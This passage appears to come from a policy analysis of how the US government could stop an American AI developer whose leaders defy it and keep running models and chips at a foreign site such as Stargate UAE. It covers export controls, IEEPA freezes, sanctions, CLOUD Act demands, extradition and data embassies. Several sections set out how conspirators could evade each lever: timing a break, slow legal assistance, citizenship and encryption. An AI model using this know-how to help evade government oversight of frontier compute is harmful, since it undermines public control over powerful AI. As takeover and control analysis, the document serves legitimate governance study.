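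The government could reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a user can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it. The government could also reply that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. This second reply is more plausible, but it would justify controls on particular answers, and the letter restricted the models as a whole.

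The courts had little time to settle the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued over the order on June 23 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*), and the government lifted the controls a week later.

The US Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would give the government clearer authority by letting the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network when that use could seriously endanger national security. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) a month before. The House bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in August. Opponents of the June order cite the bill, arguing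 that Congress would hardly need to grant a power the government already had.

The bill would make little difference to a copy in Abu Dhabi. It defines remote access as use of an item by a foreign person in a different location from the item. Emirati engineers working on site would not be using the model remotely, and an American chief executive giving instructions from California is not a foreign person. The relevant act would be sending the file abroad, and the government's legal case against that is already its strongest.

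### Why the order worked

Anthropic's own staff, not government officials, switched the models off on June 12, while the company said publicly that the order was a mistake. The models also went offline at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had strong reasons to comply, since its business is in the United States, it expected to settle the dispute soon, and it had said before that governments should be able to block unsafe models.

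Conspirators who had already decided to defy the government would have no such reasons. They would already be plotting against the state, and disobeying the letter would add one more offence. If the file had already left the country, the letter would also come too late to stop the export. The June letter also covered later transfers within a foreign country, so a similar one could forbid OpenAI to give G42 a copy held in Abu Dhabi. But if OpenAI's leaders did so anyway, no American official there could take the file back without the UAE's consent.

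An order could do more before the copy leaves. If every transfer of frontier weights abroad needed a licence, the leaders could not present a secret copy as routine business. An engineer asked to send it would know it was illegal, and a cloud company would have a legal reason to refuse. There is no such general requirement now that the Diffusion Rule is gone, and a developer can send weights to many countries without explaining why.

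The June order also gave other governments a reason to want copies. Allies that had used the models to defend their computer systems lost access to the models overnight because of a dispute between an American company and its government. A copy on their own territory, on machines their own companies ran, would have been much harder for Washington to switch off.

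## Export controls on chips already outside the United States

A copy of a model in Abu Dhabi needs chips to run on, and the United States controls those chips far more closely than it controls weights. The controls still apply after the chips arrive, so American officials would have legal powers over a developer's foreign data centers if it stopped obeying orders. However, most of those powers cover future deliveries, and few affect chips already running.

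### How the law follows a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which can require a licence to export a chip from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it to a new user or use within a foreign country. Suppose that Nvidia designs a chip in California, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and G42 installs it in Abu Dhabi. Shipping the chip to a buyer in Riyadh would be a re-export, while giving it a new user or use within the United Arab Emirates would be a transfer, even if it stayed in the same rack.

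American export controls can apply to a chip that has never been in the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends them to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expanded the list of destinations to which the foreign direct product rule applies for advanced AI chips, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). The government removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach over chips, according to Morrison Foerster.

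A developer could not easily get around this by designing its own chip. Factories have to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled data center chip, and the November rule gave designers in some countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

Other rules depend on who will use the chip and for what. The best known is the Entity List, which names companies and people who cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) applies such lists to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. A catch-all rule called General Prohibition 10 bars people from dealing with a controlled item, including using or servicing it, if they know that somebody has broken the rules with it or is about to. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that "knowing" includes being aware of a high probability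 of a violation. So if OpenAI's leaders handed chips to a new owner in Abu Dhabi without a required licence, anyone who knew this and later ran or repaired the chips would also be breaking American law.

Renting out computing was long an exception because the bureau did not count it as an export, just as it did not count the remote use of software. The November rule narrows the exception for companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center anywhere now needs a licence if it uses controlled chips to supply such a company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied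 by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts as about 16,000 units.

None of this applies to an American developer in Abu Dhabi, but the November rule shows how Commerce can regulate chips that left the factory years ago. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an existing data center that begins supplying Chinese companies on this scale needs a licence for the change of use. Those already doing so have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions". Commerce could write a similar rule about a developer that had broken with the government, but the penalty threatened in the November rule is the loss of future chips.

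### What the UAE rule changed

Before July 2026, every sale of advanced AI chips to the UAE needed a licence, and the Commerce Department was slow to grant them. In November 2025 it authorised 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). G42 alone had wanted 100,000 a year. The licences carried security and reporting requirements, and Commerce reportedly granted them only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

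*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule published in the Federal Register, took effect on July 10, 2026. It removes the UAE from two groups of countries that face extra restrictions, one concerning chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and the other missiles (D:4). It adds the UAE to Country Group A:5, which includes close American allies in Europe and Asia.

On its own, that move would have freed most chip sales to the UAE from licensing, because Commerce had been enforcing the chip licence requirement mainly for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, excluding any also in A:5 or A:6. But the July rule keeps the requirement for the UAE unless the final recipient and every end user are on a list of approved organisations.

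| Recipient in the UAE | Chips without a licence? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | State-owned companies and government contractors are not covered |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | Approval expires on April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | No expiry date; their subsidiaries are covered too |
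| Anyone else | No | Must get a licence or apply to join the list |

The approval for subsidiaries matters most to a developer that wants to own chips abroad. OpenAI could set up a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi to buy any number of chips without asking Commerce each time. Anthropic is not on the list, so it would have to apply to join it or get a licence to install chips there. It could probably still rent them from Amazon or Google, since the new limits on rented computing target companies from China and other embargoed countries.

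American companies get similar treatment elsewhere. The November rule added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts American companies as long as somebody reports the shipments. Commerce wrote these rules to keep chips away from China, and it treats an American headquarters as a reason for trust. The rules provide little protection if the danger is an American company.

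The two Emirati companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, have a harder deadline: they must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define that phrase. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. If G42 also legally became an American company, the United States would gain jurisdiction by nationality over G42, which owns the Stargate UAE building and probably its chips, and could give it orders directly. But American majority shareholders would not necessarily control the company, and the local police would still be Emirati.

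### Whether the access is "near-unfettered"

Just Security wrote that the rule offers the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, argues that, contrary to much press coverage, the rule widens the exceptions to licensing but keeps the licensing requirements. Morgan Lewis, another law firm, writes that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the UAE. The head of Core42, one of the companies that benefit from the rule, also called some of the commentary inaccurate, as Combs reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

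The law firms are right about the UAE as a whole, because an ordinary Emirati company still needs a licence to buy advanced chips despite the country's new status. Just Security is closer to the truth about the organisations on the list. The rule doesn't limit how many chips G42 can buy, require approval of individual shipments, or include any of the special security conditions in the earlier licences. G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all on the list, so Stargate UAE has about as much freedom as Just Security described, at least until April.

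Contrary to Just Security's article, end-use controls still apply to approved companies, so putting G42 on the Entity List would override its approval. The article also warned that Chinese companies could now use chips in the UAE remotely, because the limits on this had been conditions of the old licences, but the November rule has since restored a limit for large amounts of computing.

### What Washington could do the day after a break

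Suppose that in 2027 OpenAI's leaders stop obeying American orders and the UAE lets them keep using the Abu Dhabi site. Commerce could remove OpenAI and G42 from the approved list almost immediately, because export rules are exempt from the usual advance notice and public comment. The July rule took effect four days before its official publication. Commerce could also stop deliveries without a new rule by sending Nvidia an is-informed letter.

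Commerce could then put G42 on the Entity List, so that spare parts, controlled software updates and technical support needed a licence too. It could also threaten action against the UAE itself. Commerce has already listed import restrictions, new chip licensing and a lower export status among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule.

| Measure | Effect on chips already running | Effect over time |
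|---|---|---|
| Remove OpenAI and G42 from the approved list | None | New chips need a licence |
| Order suppliers to stop deliveries | None | The site stops growing and slowly wears out |
| Put G42 on the Entity List | Little | Parts, updates and support become harder to get |
| Forbid anyone to use or service the chips | Stops them only if the people on site obey | Repairs become slower and riskier |
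| Disable the chips remotely | Would stop them at once | No such system is known to exist |

Of the export controls on chips already abroad, a ban on use comes closest to shutting them down. The Commerce Department evidently thinks it could impose one. In May 2026 it clarified that Chinese-owned companies outside China need licences for advanced chips, though some had already received chips without them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), data center operators acting in good faith did not have to stop using or servicing those chips "until further notice". The bureau therefore let existing machines keep running even where it was worried about China, perhaps to avoid disruption or because it doubted that foreign operators would obey.

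In Abu Dhabi, a ban would constrain Oracle, Nvidia and any engineer who hoped to work in the United States again much more than it would constrain Emirati staff protected by their government. Losing the American engineers might do more damage than the ban itself, since few people know how to run a cluster of this size.

Some commercial software needs a key that the owner has to renew, and the bureau clarified in December 2024 how its controls cover certain software keys. The cluster could stop on the renewal date if it depended on such software. But Nvidia's basic drivers work without such a key, and export law does not generally restrict software that anyone can download freely. A developer planning a break would also have time to replace any program that could lock it out.

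### How long a data center would last without supplies

Large clusters break down often. Meta reported in 2024 that training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s involved 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Automatic systems handled almost all of them. Faulty chips or faulty chip memory caused about 220 of the interruptions. If each of these had permanently destroyed one chip, the cluster would have lost 1.3% of its chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. The real loss was probably lower, because operators can often restore a chip by restarting it.

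The next table applies this rate to the 253,000 H100-equivalents of Stargate UAE's first phase. It also shows a loss of 20% a year, because heat, dust and missing spare parts could raise the rate. The training run is again 10^26 operations.

| Years without new chips | Left at 9% loss a year | Time for the run | Left at 20% loss a year | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 253,000 | 11 days | 253,000 | 11 days |
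| 1 | 230,000 | 13 days | 202,000 | 14 days |
| 3 | 191,000 | 15 days | 130,000 | 22 days |
| 5 | 158,000 | 18 days | 83,000 | 35 days |

Even on the worse assumption, after five years the site could train a model of this size in about five weeks. Running a finished model would be easier, since each copy needs only a few servers and a fault in one copy doesn't stop the others. The weak points are probably the parts that many chips share, such as network switches, cooling pumps and electrical transformers. A failure in one of these can stop thousands of chips at once, though many companies outside the United States make replacement pumps and transformers.

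The chips would become outdated much faster than they broke. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a site that received no new chips would have 30% of its original share after one year and less than 3% after three, even if none of its chips failed. Within about two years, a company trying to build the best models there could stay competitive only if its methods were far better than its rivals'.

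A chip embargo works over years, so it would hardly affect conspirators who need only a few weeks or months, unless their plan failed to produce a quick result.

The embargo has much more effect if it starts before the chips are delivered. With only its first phase installed, Stargate UAE would have an eighth of the capacity Epoch AI projects for the finished site. If the conspirators broke with the United States in early 2027, they would probably have that eighth, while in late 2028 they might have the full capacity. American officials who doubted a developer would therefore gain a lot by slowing its deliveries early, even though they might have little evidence then and the host country would complain loudly.

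The UAE could also buy chips from smugglers or from China's Huawei, with which G42 has reportedly had ties. Huawei's chips are weaker, and moving a model and its training software onto them would take work, but a government with the UAE's money could reduce the embargo's effect through these purchases.

### Location checks and remote disabling

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the possible methods are inspections, company statements, and signals sent by the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports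 the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

The bill is one of three chip security bills that Congress may add to the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). None had become law by December 5.

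Even if the Chip Security Act passes soon, it may do little about the chips now going to the Gulf. The version that a House committee approved in March gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. The requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred, so it would apparently not cover chips already installed unless they changed hands. Commerce could also choose inspections as the method. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors came.

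Inspections abroad also depend on the host country. The Bureau of Industry and Security has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. When American officials cannot complete a check on a foreign company, the bureau can put it on the Unverified List. Suppliers then cannot use licence exceptions to ship to that company, but this penalty too affects only future deliveries.

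In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software it had developed that lets customers monitor their chips and see where they are. A data center could use it to prove that its chips had not gone to China, but a dishonest operator could decline to install it or switch it off. Even so, if thousands of chips suddenly stopped reporting, that would be a warning sign.

A location check adds almost nothing against a developer that rebels at a known site, because the chips are where everyone expects them to be. It would be more useful if the developer tried to spread its chips over several small sites, which are much harder to find than Stargate UAE.

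The main requirement of the Chip Security Act concerns detecting smuggled chips, and it doesn't oblige anyone to build a way to turn chips off remotely. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch and should not have one, because hackers or hostile governments might find it. If Congress required kill switches, manufacturers would have to build them into new chips, and the chips already running in Abu Dhabi would probably not have them.

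## The home state's hold on the company, its money and its people

The American government can freeze a company's money, forbid suppliers to work for it and arrest its leaders, sometimes within hours, whereas a chip embargo takes years to wear down a data center. These measures are very strong against a company that wants to move abroad and stay in business, but weaker against a few people who already have a model running there.

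### The case that a developer cannot leave

In an essay published on February 26, 2026, by Redwood Research and on LessWrong, Anders Woodruff made the strongest case that a frontier developer cannot leave the United States. Woodruff imagines a company that wants to escape the American government's influence completely. Renting computers from Amazon or Microsoft would keep it under that influence, so the company would have to take everything with it.

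The US president could stop such a move without Congress. Moving controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them, so the government can forbid it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A company can hardly move abroad without such transactions, because it has to lease land, hire builders and open bank accounts. Violating either set of rules can lead to prison.

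The same rules bind every American bank, cloud provider, shipping company and adviser, so the company would have to move with almost no help. It also couldn't move secretly. Woodruff compares news of the move to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects the outcry to push the president to act. Even a smuggled model might be discovered, since people would ask where a highly capable model had come from if nobody had seen it being trained.

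That leaves a desperate option, which Woodruff calls "cut losses and escape". The government probably couldn't stop individuals from leaving with their private money, but the company would lose its American chips, investors and bank accounts. Without them, it would also lose its competitive position, "unless it is already extremely far ahead of all other companies".

Woodruff concludes that stopping a company from leaving would be much easier than nationalising it, which would need Congress to act. If so, a developer that threatens to leave over a proposed law is bluffing.

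### Computing and capital

A few days later, Leicht reached a similar conclusion on economic grounds. He describes developers as "thin wrappers around available compute", so a country can't attract one just by offering its engineers a nicer place to live. Besides its million Trainium2 chips, Anthropic had more capacity coming through Google's cloud and a separate $50 billion data center deal. If all chips are counted as equal, Europe's 57,000 public accelerators would replace about 6% of the Trainium2 chips alone.

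Europe's plans were also late. The most ambitious, a 1-gigawatt supercomputer in France, had only reached a memorandum of understanding, and the European Union's "AI gigafactories" would not operate before 2028. Leicht doubted that Anthropic could move its headquarters and keep using its American computers, because the US government could restrict a foreign company's remote access to them. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed that the government was willing to try something similar.

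Leicht also argues that moving to Europe would have disrupted Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. In early 2026 the company was preparing the sale and hoped to go public before OpenAI, to attract the large investors who wanted to own part of an AI company. Moving would have meant reassuring those investors again and settling for a smaller stock exchange, perhaps London in late 2027. Anthropic has since tied itself more closely to American investors by filing an amended S-1, the document that registers shares for sale in the United States, in November 2026.

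The argument is weaker for the Gulf than for Europe. Once completed, Stargate UAE would be large enough to train frontier models, and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds manage well over $1 trillion. The funds could pay a developer's computing bills for years if the country's rulers wanted them to, but they couldn't buy enough new American chips without the US government's permission.

### Where the argument is weakest

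A developer could move abroad gradually, but Woodruff expected even that to cause a backlash, and pointed to a Biden-era rule that would have required companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. In July 2026, however, the US government made chip exports to approved companies in the UAE much easier. The Emirati ambassador welcomed the decision as a sign of trust between the two countries (Al Otaiba, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*). Woodruff could still be right, because the companies that benefit remain American and their leaders remain in the United States. But a developer can now openly acquire chips abroad that it could never have smuggled out.

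Sceptics also doubt that Washington would stop an American company from moving to an allied country when it is willing to sell chips to China. Woodruff gives three reasons to think it would. Chip sales bring profits and jobs to the United States, while a departing company takes them away. Sales also make other countries rely on American technology. And the government can restrict sales later, but would struggle to bring back a company that had left. The first two reasons are persuasive. The third holds only for chips not yet delivered, since those already in Abu Dhabi would be hard to bring back too.

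A larger problem is Woodruff's exception for a company far ahead of its rivals. Such a company could withstand losing most of its chips, and it is also the most able to attempt a power grab. Conspirators who expect to control a government in three months would care little about losing their American investors.

All of this also depends on the executive branch wanting to stop the company. The president controls export rules, emergency powers and federal prosecutors. If the president supported the plot, or thought the company too valuable to punish, most of these tools would go unused. Congress could pass a law, but the president could veto it. Courts can't freeze a company's accounts until somebody brings a case, though shareholders and state prosecutors could bring one.

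This objection is very serious for the general state-force argument, but less so for moving abroad. A company with the president on its side has little reason to hide its chips from the American government. Foreign data centers would help it mainly if it feared losing that support, for example after an election.

### What has changed since spring 2026

Woodruff predicted that the government would act against a leading developer. In June it acted against Anthropic, which complied within hours. According to Mayer Brown, another developer (OpenAI, with GPT-5.6) then gave its new models only to a small group of partners at first, because the government had asked it to. These cases support Woodruff's view that officials would act fast and companies would obey, though neither company was trying to leave the country.

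Another weakened premise is Woodruff's claim that taking a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal. This is no longer generally true of model weights, because the export control on them is gone, but an employee who takes them without permission is still stealing.

The government has also given developers a stronger reason to want foreign data centers. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who argued in June that the data center boom depends on selling AI to the whole world. Ball thinks nobody builds a $100 billion data center to serve a hundred government-approved companies. A developer that fears another such order might want some capacity abroad that foreign customers could keep using.

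### Emergency economic powers

IEEPA has the widest reach of all the tools in Woodruff's case. As the US Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States, and declare a national emergency. The president may then block or prohibit the use or transfer of any property in which a foreign country or national has any interest, and transactions involving that property.

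Suppose OpenAI's leaders keep using the Abu Dhabi site in defiance of American orders. G42, a foreign company, owns the building and probably the chips. Its ownership makes it hard for American officers to seize the machines, but this foreign interest also gives the president a legal basis for forbidding Oracle to run them. Richardson and colleagues see orders to American operators as a complement to export controls because such orders can affect chips already installed.

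The foreign threat is harder to establish, because a plot by American executives in California is a domestic threat even if some of their computers are abroad. The government could answer that the danger comes from the machines in Abu Dhabi or from the Emirati officials who protect them. Woodruff notes that the government's power to declare such threats has been read broadly, so this argument would probably be enough.

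The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA on February 20, 2026, when it ruled that the act doesn't authorise tariffs. Woodruff thinks the decision matters little here because a freeze is a prohibition, not a tax like a tariff. The Court's reasoning supports that view, since it contrasted taxes with the powers listed in the act, which presidents have long used to sanction foreigners and control Americans who trade with them.

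Even an unlawful order can stay in force for a long time. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but suspended their own decisions, so the tariffs remained in force until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Supreme Court ruled about a year after President Trump imposed the first of them. A developer whose accounts were frozen for a year would probably go out of business before it won in court.

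A developer might have a better defence for its model weights than for its money. IEEPA has an exemption for "informational materials", such as books and films, and in 2020 federal judges relied on it to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. The developer could argue that model weights, as a file of numbers, are information too. No court has ruled on this argument, and the government could try to avoid it by using export controls instead.

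### Foreign banks

An American freeze doesn't directly bind a bank in Abu Dhabi, but the United States can threaten the bank with secondary sanctions. These penalise a foreign business for dealing with a sanctioned person or company, even if the deal has nothing to do with the United States. For a large bank, the usual threat is losing access to the American banking system and therefore to most dollar payments.

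Woodruff cites two precedents. The United States used secondary sanctions to make European companies comply with its sanctions on Iran, and it pressed banks around the world to disclose accounts held by Americans. Large Emirati banks would also be vulnerable because the UAE ties its currency to the dollar and sells much of its oil for dollars.

This would cripple a company that had to pay thousands of employees and buy new chips every month. Running chips that are already installed costs far less. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for a 200-megawatt site like Stargate UAE's first phase would cost about $12 million a month. A hundred engineers earning a million dollars a year each would add about $8 million a month. The Emirati government could supply the electricity itself and pay the engineers through a small local bank with no American business. Sanctions on banks would therefore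 work mainly by making the host country's leaders reconsider their support for the company, but the US government might hesitate to sanction the banking system of a partner whose air base it uses.

### Data that American companies hold abroad

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant had no force there, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court was about to decide the question when Congress changed the law in March 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, the Court then declared the case moot.

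The CLOUD Act requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data are. It would let the US government demand that Oracle hand over files a developer stores with it in Abu Dhabi, or records of who has logged in there. The files and records could show that a secret copy of a model existed and who was using it.

But the act is a tool for gathering evidence. As Bitkower and Orpett explain, it requires communication and remote computing providers to preserve, back up or disclose their customers' data. It doesn't require them to delete a model or switch off a computer, and giving American officials a copy leaves the original in place. If the developer had encrypted its files and kept the key, Oracle could hand over only unreadable data.

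Oracle might also face contradictory orders. The US Department of Justice acknowledges that more than one country's laws may apply to the same provider. If the UAE forbade the disclosure, Oracle's managers in Texas would risk American penalties if the company refused to hand over the data, and its staff in Abu Dhabi would risk arrest if it complied. Engineers in the United States might still be able to copy the data remotely, unless someone in Abu Dhabi had cut the connection.

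### The board and the shareholders

People inside the company can also act, and they don't need the president's approval. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so their directors owe the company legal duties under Delaware law. The board can dismiss a chief executive who is plotting against the state. Shareholders can ask a Delaware court to stop an unlawful transfer of assets, and the court can hear an urgent case within days.

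A dismissal can fail if employees don't accept it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and he was back within five days. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders couldn't replace the board against his will.

A parent company may also struggle to replace the managers of a foreign subsidiary. If OpenAI's board dismissed the managers of a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi, it would normally have to register their replacements with an Emirati authority. If officials refused to register them, the old managers could keep signing contracts and giving orders. Corporate law is therefore most useful before any break with the home state, when a suspicious director can still ask why the company is sending weights abroad and who will have the keys.

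### Arrest and extradition

If the leaders are still in San Francisco, federal officers can arrest them the same day. The arrests might end the plot even if the chips abroad keep running, because few other people may know what to do with them. Well-prepared conspirators would have someone in Abu Dhabi ready to take over, or would send their leaders there before the break.

The United States has no extradition treaty with the UAE. A 2016 Congressional Research Service list also shows none with Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman. Iraq was the only Persian Gulf country with one. The United States has treaties with more than 100 countries, including Norway, France and Japan. If a developer had data centers in one of those countries, its leaders would be less safe fleeing there.

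A country can extradite a fugitive without a treaty. The United States accepts fugitives with or without one, according to Arnold & Porter's *International Extradition* (2020), but it generally won't hand anyone over without a treaty, so it can't easily promise to do the same in return. In November 2025 Dubai handed over Antonio Brown, a former American football player wanted for attempted murder, about five months after Miami police obtained a warrant (Al-Monitor, *NFL star Antonio Brown extradited from Dubai*, 2025). In July 2026 Qatar handed over Abdullah Anwar, who was accused of fraud and money laundering, according to the IRS (2026).

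The UAE doesn't shelter every fugitive. It received 576 extradition requests in 2025, and its courts had ruled on 178 of them by September 2026, when the justice minister gave the figures, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). The rest were under review or waiting for more information. The minister's best example was Daniel Kinahan, an alleged leader of an Irish crime group, whom police arrested within 48 hours of Ireland's request. But his case went through Dubai's highest court, and the UAE did not hand him over until August 9, more than three months after his arrest.

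Other cases took longer. The National (2026) reports that Denmark waited about 11 months for Sanjay Shah, whom it wanted for a very large tax fraud, and that Belgium waited almost four years for an alleged drug trafficker. An AI developer's leaders might need only a few weeks abroad to achieve their aims.

They would also have better legal defences than an ordinary criminal. The lawyer Barnes writes that the UAE can refuse a request of a political character. A plot to seize a government is plainly political, so American prosecutors would do better to charge the leaders with fraud or export violations. Barnes adds that a request will probably fail if everything happened outside the requesting country and that country shows no legal basis for its jurisdiction. Leaders who did all their plotting in Abu Dhabi could use this argument, though Washington could reasonably answer that it has jurisdiction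 over a plot against the American government.

Emirati citizenship would further protect a developer's leaders, since the UAE's constitution forbids the extradition of citizens. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, is an Emirati citizen and reportedly went to the United States voluntarily in 2023 to face charges. According to Al-Monitor, an American judge then refused to let him visit his family in the UAE because the United States had no extradition treaty with the country. The UAE has allowed selected foreign investors and specialists to become citizens since 2021, so it could offer citizenship to the developer's leaders too.

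A different treaty, the mutual legal assistance agreement that the United States and the UAE signed in February 2022, might help with property and evidence. Its scope includes searches, seizures and the freezing of assets but not extradition (US Senate, *Treaty with the United Arab Emirates on Mutual Legal Assistance*, 2025). President Biden sent it to the Senate in January 2025, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee lists no action since, so it is apparently not yet in force.

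The UAE can still help without it, as it has done on a large scale for other countries. Al Bayan reports that it seized 82 properties at France's request in November 2025, in a case against four people. The justice minister said his country carries out a complete request for legal assistance in 35 days. In principle, Emirati police could seize chips in the same way. They would do so if the UAE's leaders had decided to abandon the developer, but those leaders could then also simply cut the power.

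### How fast each lever works

The table covers the case where the American executive branch wants to act and the developer's leaders resist. The times are rough estimates, except those for legal assistance and extradition, which come from the Emirati figures and cases above.

| Lever | What it touches | How fast it works | Must the host help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest in the United States | Leaders and staff at home | Hours | No |
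| Freeze under IEEPA | Money in American banks and dealings with Americans | Hours to days | No |
| Order to an American operator | Machines that it runs abroad | Hours, if its staff obey | It must at least not interfere |
| Secondary sanctions | Accounts and payments at foreign banks | Days to weeks | No, but it can pay the bills itself |
| CLOUD Act demand | Data that American providers control | Days, or months if they contest it | No, but it can obstruct |
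| Dismissal by the board | The company's official leadership | Days | Only for local subsidiaries |
| Refusal of chip licences | Future deliveries | Months to years | No |
| Request for legal assistance | Evidence and property in the host country | About 35 days once complete | Yes |
| Extradition | Leaders and staff abroad | Months to years | Yes |

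## What a host state can protect, and what it would want in return

Some US measures fail without the host state's cooperation, so the leaders of a developer that had broken with Washington would depend on the government in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. That government could give them a lot of protection, but it has strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, and it could seize the computing site.

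### What a host can give

A host state may help most by responding slowly to requests for legal assistance. In the 35 days that the UAE takes to process a complete request, the first phase of Stargate UAE could do three training runs of 10^26 operations. Officials could take longer by sending an incomplete request back with questions. The host would not have to defy anyone openly, and could later tell Washington that it had followed its usual procedure.

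A host can also forbid companies on its territory to obey foreign orders. The European Union has done this since 1996 for certain American sanctions. But when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, Total, Maersk and many other European companies left Iran because they had more to lose in America. An Emirati law of this kind probably wouldn't keep Oracle operating in the Emirates either. It would have more effect on G42 and on local staff, who have more to fear from the Emirati police than from a court in Texas.

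Guards and electricity would cost the host little. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the planned 5-gigawatt campus could at full capacity use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. At that ratio, the 200-megawatt first phase would use about 1%, which the country could supply indefinitely.

Diplomatic cover might be worth more than any of this. The host could declare that it owned the site, or that its armed forces relied on it. American action against the chips would then start a dispute with a friendly government, whose rulers, unlike fugitive executives, can call the White House and ask for time.

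### Data embassies

Some governments offer foreign data centers legal protection in advance. A data embassy is a data center that the host state agrees to treat as subject to another state's law. The actual agreements and laws do not put a company out of everyone's reach, although the name suggests the kind of refuge a dissident might find in an embassy.

Estonia set up the best-known data embassy in Luxembourg, to keep its government's data and systems available if something happened to its own data centers. The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) bars Luxembourg's police, judges and soldiers from entering without Estonia's approval, which it presumes in a fire or similar emergency. No court can seize the equipment, and Estonia may encrypt whatever it sends. Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice.

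All of this protects Estonia as a state. The equipment has immunity because it belongs to Estonia, and Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the agreement gives no privileges to individuals. If the United States had a similar agreement with the UAE, Emirati police would have to stay out of the protected rooms, but the American government would decide who else could go in.

Saudi Arabia has proposed extending the idea to companies. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on April 14, 2025. The draft describes three kinds of "hub", each of which is a data center or a separate part of one. The table is based on Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*.

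| Hub | Who hosts, and for whom | Whose law applies | Agreement between the two states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for itself | That government's | Required |
| Extended | A company, for itself or its subscribers | The foreign country's | Required, and the foreign government must guarantee the company's compliance |
| Virtual | A Saudi provider, for its customers | That of an approved state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated | Not necessarily |

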